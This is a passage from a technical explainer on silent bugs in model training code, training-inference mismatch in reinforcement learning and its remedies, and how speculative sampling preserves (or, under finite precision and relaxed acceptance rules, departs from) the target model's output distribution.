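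TTrace estimates a threshold for each tensor by perturbing the input to imitate rounding, while Plumbline measures actual noise and allows a fixed multiple of it. TTrace's reference is a single-device version that can share the framework's code for the model, including any faults in it. Plumbline avoids this by using the code from the model's release as its reference, unless the framework runs that code too. If no trusted code exists, as with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the step check gives no verdict.

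### How little a falling loss proves

The loss can fall steadily during training even when the program has a problem, though engineers often take a steady fall as a sign that the program works. Wen and colleagues tested three training frameworks with five recent models in September and October 2026 and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error message and the loss kept falling. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that also passed Plumbline's whole-run checks, which test whether a run follows its recipe and trains stably to the end. These checks were the first to find 20 of the 29 other problems, but only one of the silent ones.

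In one case, the program loaded OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b and transposed a weight matrix in each of the 32 experts. The matrices are square, so the transposition didn't change their shapes. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss is the average negative log probability of the correct token, so 1.48 corresponds to a typical probability of 23%, and 17.08 to about 1 in 26 million. The loss still fell during training, because gradient descent can improve even a badly damaged model, and the run passed the whole-run checks. An agent found the mistake by reading the code that converts the weights, and the step check confirmed it.

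Comparing the starting loss with the expected value would have caught this fault, but other faults leave the loss looking normal. For example, the training program for GLM-5.3-Flash omitted the end-of-reply token from the loss, so the model did not learn when to stop. The loss on all the other tokens fell as usual.

Another program stored its weights only in bf16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005. For a weight near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. The training algorithm, AdamW, typically changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, so the new value usually rounds back to the old one. In the test, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same.

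A loss curve is more informative when compared with that of a correct run, provided one knows how much correct runs vary. When GLM-5.3-Flash resumed training from a saved state, the program did not restore the training algorithm's step count. The loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. The 3.7% difference clearly indicates a fault, but without the 0.02% figure it could be mistaken for ordinary variation. Plumbline had already found the problem by comparing the saved and restored states bit by bit.

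### Two engines for one model

Reinforcement learning adds another way for small numerical differences to affect training. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. Most teams generate the answers with a fast engine such as vLLM and compute the gradients with a separate training engine. The two engines load the same weights but use different kernels, so they can give the same token different probabilities. This is called training-inference mismatch, and it is why DeepSeek wanted both engines to produce identical bits.

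A model with two possible tokens, A and B, shows how this affects the updates. The training engine gives each a probability of 0.5, but the generating engine gives A 0.52 and B 0.48. Both tokens always earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If the model picks A, the update raises A's logit by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and if it picks B, the update lowers it by the same amount. The average push on A is then

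```
samples from the training engine:     0.50 × 0.5 − 0.50 × 0.5 = 0
samples from the generating engine:   0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02
```

Training on the second set of samples makes A more likely, although A is no better than B. If the generating engine keeps favouring A, the error has the same direction at every step, so it does not average out.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether such differences are enough to ruin a training run. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The two engines share the same model code and the same deterministic, batch-invariant kernels. The paper compares models trained with VeXact and with vLLM under otherwise equal conditions.

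The first comparison used REINFORCE, a simple method that uses each batch of answers for only one update. With several updates per batch, the weights would move away from those that produced the answers, and the effect of that would be hard to separate from the effect of the mismatch. The team trained the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on mathematics problems and validated it on AIME'24.

| Engine | Training reward | Validation reward |
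|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline that began after step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact, highest reported | 0.753 | 0.534 |

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was also much more stable with VeXact. In a related run with vLLM, the average difference between the engines was small, but for a few tokens their log probabilities differed by almost 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

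The team also tested GRPO, a common method that makes several updates per batch. For each token, GRPO divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the answer, and limits the effect of large ratios. With VeXact, Qwen3-1.7B kept a training reward of about 0.93. With vLLM, the result depended on where the old probability came from:

- If the training engine recomputed it, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and was close to zero after step 1,665. The recomputed probabilities are not the ones that actually produced the answers.
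- If vLLM supplied it, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. The old probabilities were then correct, but the gradient still improved the training engine's version of the model, and the gains did not fully carry over to vLLM.

In a short test of the second set-up, 17.3% of the token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from what the rewards implied, compared with none under VeXact. The GRPO comparison gave the same overall result with three seeds, a second data set and a Llama model, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain it. This is good evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse, at least on mathematics problems, the only tasks in the study.

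### Removing the mismatch or compensating for it

| Remedy | Effect on the difference between the engines |
|---|---|
| The same deterministic, batch-invariant kernels in both engines | Removes it |
| Fp16 instead of bf16 | Reduces the part that comes from rounding |
| Importance sampling | Leaves it and reweights the samples to compensate |
| Lowering the learning rate during training | Does not correct it, but makes each update smaller and seems to limit its growth |

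If the two engines run on different numbers of GPUs, removing the difference also requires tree-based kernels.

Importance sampling multiplies each token's update by p/q, where p is the training engine's probability and q is the generating engine's. In the two-token example, A gets the weight 0.50/0.52 and B gets 0.50/0.48. The average push becomes 0.52 × (0.50/0.52) × 0.5 − 0.48 × (0.50/0.48) × 0.5, which is correctly zero.

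This correction works on average but can be very noisy, because a token with a tiny q gets a huge weight. The weight for a whole answer is the product of the ratios of all its tokens, so 1,000 ratios of 1.01 give a weight of about 21,000. Most methods therefore cap the weights or discard extreme cases, which brings back some of the bias.

The evidence on these capped versions is mixed. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which collapsed after about 300 steps. They tried several forms of importance sampling, and only a cap on each token's weight prevented the collapse. Most of the others just delayed it, and training then collapsed more completely than it did with no correction. The VeXact team came close to the results of their bit-matched engine by capping the token weights and also discarding answers whose total mismatch was too large. So training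 can be stable without identical bits, though the team points out that there is no principled way to choose the thresholds without a bit-matched engine to compare against.

#### Higher precision

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) treats the mismatch as a problem of precision and concludes that switching from bf16 to fp16 can "virtually eliminate" it. Fp16 rounds about eight times more finely than bf16, but the training and inference engines still round differently. Zhang and colleagues report that the switch did not prevent collapse in their experiments.

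Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, offer a likely reason why fp16 helps some models more than others. They compared the logits that two engines computed for the same text. In a model without experts, the differences were all small and consistent with bf16 rounding. In a model with experts, most were also small, but a few were very large. A model with experts chooses among them by score. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can make the engines choose different ones, which sends the token through different weights. Finer rounding makes this rarer but cannot rule it out. Another remedy is to record the generating engine's choice of experts and repeat it during training, which removes the disagreement over experts but not the rounding differences.

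Yu and colleagues also propose a different cap for importance sampling. They measure the disagreement between the engines as ε, the difference between the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) that the two engines give to the sampled token. The importance weight is then

```
p/q = p + (1 − p) · e^ε
```

If e^ε is 5, a token with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 3, while one with p = 0.99 gets only 1.04. The engines differ by the same amount in both cases, but capping the weight at 2 affects only the first token. The new method, calibrated importance sampling, limits e^ε instead of the weight. Its standard limit is 3.3, which lowers the two weights to 2.15 and 1.023.

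The table shows the average accuracy of three mixture-of-experts models on five mathematics benchmarks, over three seeds. IcePop is an earlier method that ignores tokens whose weight falls outside a fixed range.

| Model | No correction | Fp16 | Fixed cap | IcePop | Calibrated cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 30.99% | 31.02% | 31.40% | 34.18% | 34.78% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.83% | 36.07% | 36.02% | 36.73% | 37.16% |
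| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.26% | 68.53% | 69.14% | 68.99% | 69.88% |

Fp16 made almost no difference here, which fits the explanation that the choice of experts causes the largest disagreements. The calibrated cap did best for all three models, but its lead over IcePop was less than one point and comparable to the variation between seeds for the first two.

#### Smaller updates

In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the mismatch grew as training went on, together with the noise in the gradient, and lowering the learning rate from 1e-6 to 1e-7 suppressed it. They therefore argue that the mismatch is not a fixed property of the two engines. They suspect that training moves the weights into regions where the network magnifies rounding differences more, but leave the question open.

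The method lowers the learning rate only after a warning sign, a sudden increase in answer length, because a low rate from the start would waste time while training is still stable. In both models tested, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, the average answer suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more around step 100. The bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the answer length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. The method halves the rate at 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs, and again after each further interval of the same length, down to a tenth of the original value. This kept the training of both models stable and improved their best validation accuracy.

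Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, reach a different view by separating two effects. They use "mismatch" more broadly, to include the case where the generating engine still has old weights because the training engine has moved on. With the logarithms of a token's probabilities, the total difference splits exactly into two parts:

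```
policy lag             =  training engine, new weights  −  training engine, old weights
numerical discrepancy  =  training engine, old weights  −  generating engine, old weights
```

In their runs, the numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant and only the lag grew. This does not refute Zhang and colleagues, whose runs lasted hundreds or thousands of steps rather than 40. Zhang and colleagues also used a different measure, which adds up the token differences over a whole answer and so can increase simply because the answers get longer.

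Li and colleagues also show that a remedy can work for one part and fail for the other. They measured how far each trained model was from a model trained without added mismatch, and divided this by the distance between two independent runs of the latter. A value near 1 therefore means that the remedy left no more difference than a new run would. They compared importance sampling with score centering, which calculates the unwanted average push, such as the 0.02 in the example, and subtracts it. For Qwen3-0.6B, they obtained these results on a number puzzle:

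| Remedy | Generating engine in 8-bit precision: distance, accuracy | Generating engine with old weights: distance, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7, 26.4% | 345, 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 0.74, 43.2% | 4.50, 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.80, 46.5% | 31.7, 12.2% |
| Both | 1.11, 46.0% | 2.10, 32.0% |

Training without added mismatch reached 46.5%. Score centering matched this when the only problem was low precision, but when the generating engine used old weights, even the combination fell well short. Training updates cause this lag, so any error left after a correction affects the next update and can increase the next lag. The team therefore also copies the new weights to the generating engine whenever the importance weights become too uneven, which prevented collapses on Qwen3-1.7B. A bit-matched engine such as VeXact would remove the numerical discrepancy but not the lag, because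 even identical programs give different probabilities when their weights differ.

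## How speculative sampling preserves the output distribution

Importance sampling reweights tokens drawn from the wrong distribution. Speculative sampling instead rejects some of the tokens and replaces them, so that the final text has the right probabilities. A draft model that needs less compute proposes tokens with probabilities q, and the target model, whose output the user wants, checks them against its own probabilities p. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method independently. The second paper uses q for the target and p for the draft.

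### Why checking is faster than writing

A language model normally needs one forward pass per token, because each token depends on the ones before it. In every pass, the chip reads all the weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic when the chip is serving few requests at once. Given a draft of the next few tokens, the model can compute its probabilities at all these positions in one pass. Chen and colleagues observed that scoring a short draft takes about as long as generating one token. The chip reads the same weights and nearly the same KV cache in both cases, and messages between chips take about the same time whether they carry data for one token or a few.

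The target model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and takes 14.1 milliseconds per token, while the draft model takes 1.8. Drafting four tokens and checking them therefore takes roughly 4 × 1.8 + 14.1 = 21.3 milliseconds and yields up to five tokens. Chinchilla alone would take 70.5 milliseconds to generate five. Because some drafted tokens are rejected, the measured average was 7.52 milliseconds per token for summaries and 5.73 for program code.

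The method saves time but increases the amount of arithmetic. By the formulas of Leviathan and colleagues, if the draft model proposes three tokens at a time and each has a 70% chance of acceptance, each pass of the target model yields 2.53 tokens on average. The target model then does 1.58 times as much arithmetic per token as usual, so a server with no spare computing power gains nothing.

### The algorithm

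One round with K proposals works as follows:

1. The draft model samples K tokens one after another from its distributions q.
2. The target model computes its distributions p for these K positions and the one after them, in a single pass.
3. Going from left to right, the program accepts each proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the residual distribution. This is the positive part of p − q, divided by its sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.
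5. If it accepts all K proposals, it draws a bonus token from p at the next position.

Each round produces between 1 and K + 1 tokens.

### Why the output follows p

Take one position and one token x. The draft model proposes x with probability q(x), so the probability that it proposes x and the program accepts it is

```
q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))
```

The program rejects the proposal in all remaining cases. Since the probabilities p add up to 1, the probability r of a rejection is

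```
r = 1 − sum of min(p(x), q(x)) = sum of max(0, p(x) − q(x))
```

The residual distribution divides by this same sum, so x comes out as a replacement with probability r · max(0, p(x) − q(x))/r = max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two ways of producing x gives

```
min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)
```

If q(x) is larger than p(x), the two terms are p(x) and 0. Otherwise they are q(x) and p(x) − q(x).

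For an example with three possible tokens, let p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1):

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Draft q | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of accepting a proposal | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Residual distribution | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Added by replacements (0.3 × residual) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
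| Output | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

The draft model proposes B twice as often as it should, so the program rejects half of these proposals and replaces them with A or C, which the draft model proposes too rarely. If the program drew the replacements from p, some of them would be B, and the output distribution would be (0.45, 0.39, 0.16). Classical rejection sampling can draw replacements from p, but only because it accepts less often. Leviathan and colleagues explain that it accepts x with probability p(x)/(M·q(x)), where M is the largest value of p/q for any token. Here M is 2, so the acceptance rate would fall from 70% to 50%.

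The rejection probability r equals the total variation distance between p and q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In the example, the event "B" has probability 0.3 under p and 0.6 under q, and no other event differs by more than 0.3. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no other acceptance rule for a single draft can reject less often and still preserve the distribution. For one token, this is because the probability of drafting and accepting x can't exceed q(x), the probability that the draft model proposes x, or p(x), the probability that x should have in the output. The standard rule already achieves the smaller of the two.

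The result extends to whole texts by induction. Suppose the first t tokens have the same joint probability as under the target model. The next token may be an accepted proposal, a replacement or a bonus token, depending on what happened earlier in the round. But the program uses new random numbers for it, so in every case its probability given the text so far is the target model's probability, p. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the target model's probability for all t + 1 tokens. If the target model gives A a probability of 0.5, and B a probability of 0.4 after A, the text "AB" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with or without a draft model.

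### What the guarantee covers

The proof makes no assumption about q, so a bad draft model can slow generation down but can't change the probability of any output. Leviathan and colleagues tried a table of word-pair frequencies as the draft model for a translation model with 11 billion parameters. The target accepted about a fifth of its proposals, enough for a calculated speedup of 1.25×. The method also works with settings such as temperature that reshape the probabilities before sampling, and p then stands for the reshaped distribution.

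However, the same seed can produce different text under the two methods. Suppose the first two random numbers are 0.6 and 0.7. Ordinary sampling from p assigns 0 to 0.5 to A and 0.5 to 0.8 to B, so 0.6 selects B. Speculative sampling uses the 0.6 to draw from q, where B covers 0.3 to 0.9, so it also draws B. It then rejects B because 0.7 is above B's acceptance probability of 0.5, and must output A or C. Chen and colleagues say that one cannot expect identical outputs, because the two methods use the seed differently and round differently. They compared benchmark scores instead.

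In their abstract, Leviathan and colleagues report a speedup "with identical outputs". For random sampling, this can only mean that the outputs have identical probabilities, which is also what "lossless" usually means in this field.

The time needed to generate a text also varies, because each round yields a different number of tokens. Chen and colleagues found that longer drafts made the total time more variable, even when they slightly improved the average speed.

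### Greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, the theorem does imply identical tokens in exact arithmetic, provided both programs break ties in the same way. Greedy decoding is equivalent to sampling from a distribution p that gives the target model's highest-scoring token probability 1 and every other token 0. If the draft model proposes that token, p(x)/q(x) is at least 1 and the program accepts it. Any other proposal has p(x) = 0, so the program rejects it and samples from the residual, which contains only the highest-scoring token. Rounding can still change which token scores highest when the margin is small.

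### Fixing the text for a given seed

Ordinary speculative sampling can also produce different text when only the draft model changes. In *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) asked a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model whether NP-hard problems can be approximated efficiently. The model gave three different answers when run with no draft model, a 9-billion-parameter draft model and a 2-billion-parameter one. When they used their drafter-invariant method, all three answers were the same.

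The method uses the seed to fix a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for every possible token i at each position. Each model then makes its own choice from the same numbers:

```
draft model:   the token with the smallest  −ln(uᵢ)/qᵢ
target model:  the token with the smallest  −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ
```

If the choices agree, the program accepts the proposal and continues. If not, it uses the target model's choice and discards the rest of the draft. Either way, the output is the target model's choice, which doesn't depend on q. That choice also has the correct distribution, because −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ is distributed like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate pᵢ, and event i happens first with probability pᵢ.

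In the example, let u = (0.6, 0.5, 0.1) for A, B and C. The target's values are about 1.0, 2.3 and 11.5, so it chooses A. The draft model's values are 1.7, 1.2 and 23.0, so it proposes B, and the program replaces B with A. A better draft model with q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would have proposed A, saving time without changing the text.

Sharing random numbers lowers the acceptance rate somewhat. A formula that Daliri and colleagues prove gives 69.4% for the original p and q, against 70% for the standard rule. For distributions this far apart, the rate could be as low as 0.7/1.3, or 54%. On real probabilities from Gemma models, it was often close to the best possible. Kobus and Gündüz (2025), in *Speculative Decoding via Exponential Races*, use the same shared random numbers and report speeds that match the standard method. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding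 and Lossy Compression* (2025) extends drafter invariance to several drafts at once.

To get the same text without a draft model, the ordinary program must also choose its tokens by this formula and use the same numbers at each position. Rounding can still change which token is chosen when two tokens have almost the same value.

### Rules that accept more tokens

Many systems accept more proposals than the standard rule allows, because each rejection discards the rest of the draft. *Speculative Decoding* (2022) did this for greedy decoding by accepting any token that ranked high enough and scored close enough to the best one. Such rules do not preserve the output distribution or, in the greedy case, the exact text.

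Leviathan and colleagues describe an optional "lenience" setting l between 0 and 1, which changes the acceptance probability to min(1, p(x)/(l·q(x))). With l = 0.5, the program in the example accepts every proposal, so the output follows q. Lenience still guarantees that no token becomes more than 1/l times as likely as under p. B reaches this limit, since its probability doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. There is no corresponding lower limit, so some tokens can become much rarer. For the translation model, l = 0.5 raised the speedup from 2.5× to 3.1×.

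*EARS* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. It adds a tolerance of β(1 − max p) to the acceptance probability, so the rule is looser when the target model is less certain. With β = 0.1, the paper's setting, the tolerance in the example is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the chance of accepting B rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The accepted shares become (0.3, 0.33, 0.1). If the replacements still come from the residual, the output is (0.48, 0.33, 0.19), a total variation distance of 0.03 from p. But the paper does not mention the residual, and describes the target model as generating the text from the rejected position onwards. If this means drawing from p, the output is (0.435, 0.411, 0.154) and the distance grows to 0.11. Sun and colleagues regard rejections of plausible tokens as bad luck, but in the example these rejections bring B's probability down from 0.6 to 0.3.

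Yin and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. For any rule that accepts each token at least as often as the standard one, even with the best choice of replacements,

```
rejection probability + distance of the output from p = distance between p and q
```

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.3. The standard rule has a rejection probability of 0.3 and a distance of 0, while *EARS* with the residual has a rejection probability of 0.27 and a distance of 0.03. *DIVERSED* (2026) treats choosing a relaxed rule as a search for a good balance between rejection probability and distance.

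Typical acceptance, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Medusa*, introduced, ignores q altogether. It accepts a token if

```
p(x) > min(ε, δ · e^(−H))
```

where H is the entropy of p, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, and ε and δ are constants. For the example, e^(−H) is about 0.36. Cai and colleagues tested values of ε from 0.01 to 0.25, with δ set to √ε. Even the strictest of these gives a threshold of only 0.18, which all three tokens exceed. If the proposals are random draws from q, the output again follows q. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) notes that the threshold is constant for a given p, so the rule has no way to compensate for a draft model that proposes B too often. *Medusa* itself proposes the top-ranked predictions of extra output layers instead of random draws, so its output need not follow q either.

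Cai and colleagues argue that matching the distribution is usually unnecessary, because people raise the temperature to get more varied text and any plausible token will do. They also write that the standard method can reject proposals even when the two models' distributions are identical, but the rule above never does, since p(x)/q(x) is then always 1. Their main argument is reasonable for creative writing, where typical acceptance scored about as well as random sampling at the stricter thresholds. It is weaker where the probabilities themselves matter, as in reinforcement learning, where a relaxed rule would add another source of training-inference mismatch.

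Margin-aware rules accept a proposed token if the target model's score for it is close to the highest score. *MARS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the second-ranked token if its logit is more than 0.9 times the highest logit, and replaces any other mismatch with the top token. This ratio can change even when the probabilities do not. If the top token A has a logit of 10 and the proposed token B has a logit of 9.49, the ratio is 0.95 and *MARS* accepts B. Subtracting 6 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the ratio to 0.87, so *MARS* replaces B with A. *Margins, Not Windows* (Urbán, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing probabilities, and accepts any proposed token at least 0.2 times as likely as the top one.

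The table applies these rules to the example, with proposals drawn at random from q:

| Rule | Rejection probability | Output (A, B, C) | Distance from p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 |
| Tolerance-adjusted, β = 0.1, with the residual | 0.27 | 0.48, 0.33, 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Lenience, l = 0.5 | 0 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Typical acceptance, any tested threshold | 0 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.30 |
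| Probability ratio of at least 0.2 | 0 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Logit ratio above 0.9, highest logit 10 | 0.10 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 0.30 |

The logit rule does worst here. It rejects a tenth of the proposals, but its output distribution is no closer to p than that of a program that accepts everything, and it never outputs C, although the target model gives C a probability of 20%.

Developers of relaxed rules usually defend them by reporting task accuracy. The complete system of Urbán and colleagues, which also adapts the shape of the draft, ran up to 56% faster than a version that preserves the target's output, and kept 94–96% of its accuracy on average. *EARS* increased throughput by 18% on open-ended questions, while accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 96.44% to 95.60%. On 1,319 test problems, that is 11 fewer correct answers, which chance could explain. But accuracy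 can stay the same while the distribution changes, because many texts lead to the same correct answer.

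## Where running engines depart from the speculative sampling guarantee

The proof that speculative sampling preserves the output distribution assumes exact arithmetic and correct software. Chen and colleagues limited their claim to "within hardware numerics". Text generated with a draft model often differs from text generated without one, even under greedy decoding, where the theorem implies identical tokens. Some of these differences come from rounding, which normally changes a token only when it was almost tied with another. Others come from programming mistakes, which can change the output by any amount, so engineers need to tell the two apart.

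### Why checking several tokens at once changes the rounding

Ordinary decoding sends one token through the model per pass. A pass that verifies four proposals sends five, because it includes the last settled token, so the matrices have five rows instead of one. As with a change in batch size, the GPU library may then select a different kernel, and greedy decoding can choose a different token if the logits change by more than the gap between the top two. Suppose the top two logits are 20.25 and 20.125. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart in this range, so if the higher logit drops by one step and the lower one rises by one, greedy decoding chooses the other token.

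*Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) measured how often the output of a system called Orthrus differs from that of the original model, Qwen3-1.7B. Orthrus adds a component to this language model to draft several tokens in parallel, which the original model then checks. Its developers call it strictly lossless. Koziev and colleagues ran 1,190 prompts with greedy decoding, generated up to 128 tokens for each, and counted the outputs that matched the original model's token for token. They tested both the released model and one they had trained.

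| Number format | Released model | Independently trained model |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 45% | 43% |
| fp16 | 87% | 87% |
| fp32 | 100% | 100% |

The rule for accepting tokens is the same in all three formats, so a mistake in it would probably have shown up in fp32 too.

The match rate also depended on the task. In bf16, the released model matched on 88% of English grammar corrections but only 11% of English poems, which offer many more nearly equal word choices. Koziev and colleagues also found that the original model was less certain about the outputs that did not match. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1, averaged 1.11 for matching outputs and 1.28 for the rest.

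The released model showed no systematic loss on three downstream benchmarks. In bf16, it scored 42.4% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, against 40.0% for the original, and 36.6% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, against 40.2%. The HumanEval scores have a standard error of almost 4 points, so a real loss of several points could go unnoticed. The tests did not cover long reasoning or tool use, where one changed token could have larger consequences.

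*Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026), a study from Intel, looked more closely at where the differences arise. It used Qwen3-0.6B in bf16, with a reference that processes one token per pass. The proposals came from prompt lookup, which needs no draft model. It finds an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens in the text and proposes the tokens that followed.

Verifying four proposals per pass changed 90 of 150 outputs, or 60%. Rerunning the reference changed none of 60 outputs, so the reference was repeatable. Two routine changes unrelated to speculation had at least as much effect. Padding the prompt to a multiple of 64 tokens changed 68% of outputs, and processing four prompts together changed 69%.

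In these three comparisons, the outputs first diverged at 296 places. At every one of them, the reference's top two logits differed by 0.375 or less, and at 39% they were exactly tied. Only 10.9% of all positions had a margin that small, and the median margin was 3.12. After 64 tokens, 32% of outputs had diverged, and after 128 tokens, 60% had, since longer texts contain more near ties.

Few of the changes affected the answer. Among the multiple-choice questions where speculation changed the text, 52 had an identifiable answer letter in both versions, and the letter never differed.

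### How the cache carries the noise

When Khan and Kumar R used an ordinary single-token pass to recompute tokens with small margins (up to 0.375), 58 of 100 outputs still differed from the reference, compared with 61 without recomputation.

The failure comes from the KV cache, where a verification pass stores keys and values that are rounded differently from the reference's and are reused for later tokens. The single-token pass that follows uses the same kernels as the reference but computes from these different values.

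To separate the two effects, the study fed the reference's text to the model and counted how often the top token changed at 5,253 positions:

| Tokens per pass | Passes that wrote the cache | Changed top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Single-token | 40 |
| One | Five-token | 42 |
| Five | Five-token | 37 |

A noisy cache alone changed about as many tokens as a wide pass alone, and combining them changed no more than either did alone. A token changes when noise reverses a near tie between candidate tokens, so a second source of noise can undo a change as well as cause one.

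When Khan and Kumar R recomputed exactly the tokens on which verification and reference disagreed, which a real engine could not identify, 49 of 100 outputs still differed, so the timing of the recomputation was not the main problem. Rebuilding the generated part of the cache with single-token passes before each recomputation removed every difference, but took 7.24 passes per token, compared with one for ordinary decoding and 0.75 for speculation in this test. Lowering the threshold to 0.125 also removed every difference, but at 3.55 passes per token it was still far slower than ordinary decoding.

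Fixing the width of the passes worked better. The engine processed five tokens in every pass, filling any places left without proposals with a dummy token. Decoding with and without proposals then gave identical text on all 100 prompts, and decoding with proposals still took 0.75 passes per token. LLM-42 relies on the same principle when it reruns tokens in passes of constant size. However, both fixed-width versions differed from the single-token reference on 66 prompts. Fixed-width passes therefore make speculation consistent with ordinary decoding only if ordinary decoding uses the same width.

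On the tested GPU and software, passes of four, five and six tokens gave identical logits to one another, but no multi-token pass gave the same full set of logits as a single-token pass. The pass sizes that match one another may differ on other hardware.

Khan and Kumar R compared the single-token reference and the verification pass with an fp32 version of the model at 5,380 positions. The reference chose a different token from fp32 at 34 positions and the verification pass did so at 24, so the reference was not more accurate. Matching the reference matters for reproducibility, but a mismatch doesn't mean that speculation made the calculation worse.

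### Agreement at one position and over a whole text

A match rate is hard to interpret unless we know what text each program received. *FACT* (Fares, Hajj Hassan and colleagues, 2026) compared speculative and ordinary decoding for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in bf16. When both methods received the same preceding text at every position, they chose the same token at 12,672 of 12,800 positions (99.0%). When each continued from its own output, agreement fell to 79.9%, because one changed token can lead to many later differences.

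A small rate of disagreement per token can also affect most complete texts. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 128-token text would have only a 0.99¹²⁸, or 28%, chance of matching throughout. The same program would then have a match rate of 99% when counted by token and 28% when counted by text.

Comparing speculative and ordinary decoding on the same preceding text is more useful for finding faults, because every position is a separate test. Fares and colleagues found that the top two logits were at most two units in the last place apart at all 128 disagreements, and exactly tied at about 92% of them. In fp32, the two decoding methods agreed at all 52,224 tested positions.

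### How small errors add up when tokens are sampled

With random sampling, rounding slightly shifts the token probabilities. The acceptance rule preserves whatever distribution the verification pass computes, including its rounding errors. If p′ is that distribution and p is the one from ordinary decoding, the error for one token is the total variation distance between p′ and p.

Suppose this distance is at most ε at every position, whatever the text so far. One can then pair the random draws of the two programs so that, as long as their texts agree, the next token also agrees with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This is the same calculation that gives the acceptance rate of a draft model. All T tokens agree with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, so for the whole text

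```
total variation distance ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T
```

For ε = 1e-4 and T = 10,000, the bound is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. A property of the text could therefore be up to about 63 percentage points more likely under one program than under the other, even though the distribution for each token differs by at most 0.01 percentage points.

This worst case occurs, for example, if ordinary decoding never writes a certain symbol and the other program writes it with probability 1e-4 at each position. About 63% of the other program's 10,000-token texts then contain the symbol. The effect is much smaller if every token is a coin toss and one program gives heads a probability of 0.5001 instead of 0.5. The error per token is the same, but 10,000 tosses contain on average one extra head, while the number of heads varies by chance by about 50, so the distance between the two distributions of whole texts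 is only about 0.008.

Rounding is closer to the coin example because, unlike a software fault, it changes each probability by a limited factor. If no logit moves by more than 0.01, no probability changes by more than about 2% of its value, so a forbidden symbol still has probability zero.

An ε of 1e-4 is optimistic for bf16, however. If two tokens are tied and rounding raises one logit by 0.125, that token's probability rises from 50% to 53.1%. If every position had an error this large, the bound would be close to 1 after about a hundred tokens and guarantee almost nothing.

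### Batches whose texts grow at different speeds

Servers usually process several texts together, and speculation makes this harder because each text may have a different number of proposals accepted per round. Many programs store a batch as a rectangular array, so if one text gains four tokens and another gains one, the program has to add padding to the second. It must also keep the token positions, the mask that hides padding from attention, and the cached keys and values aligned for every text.

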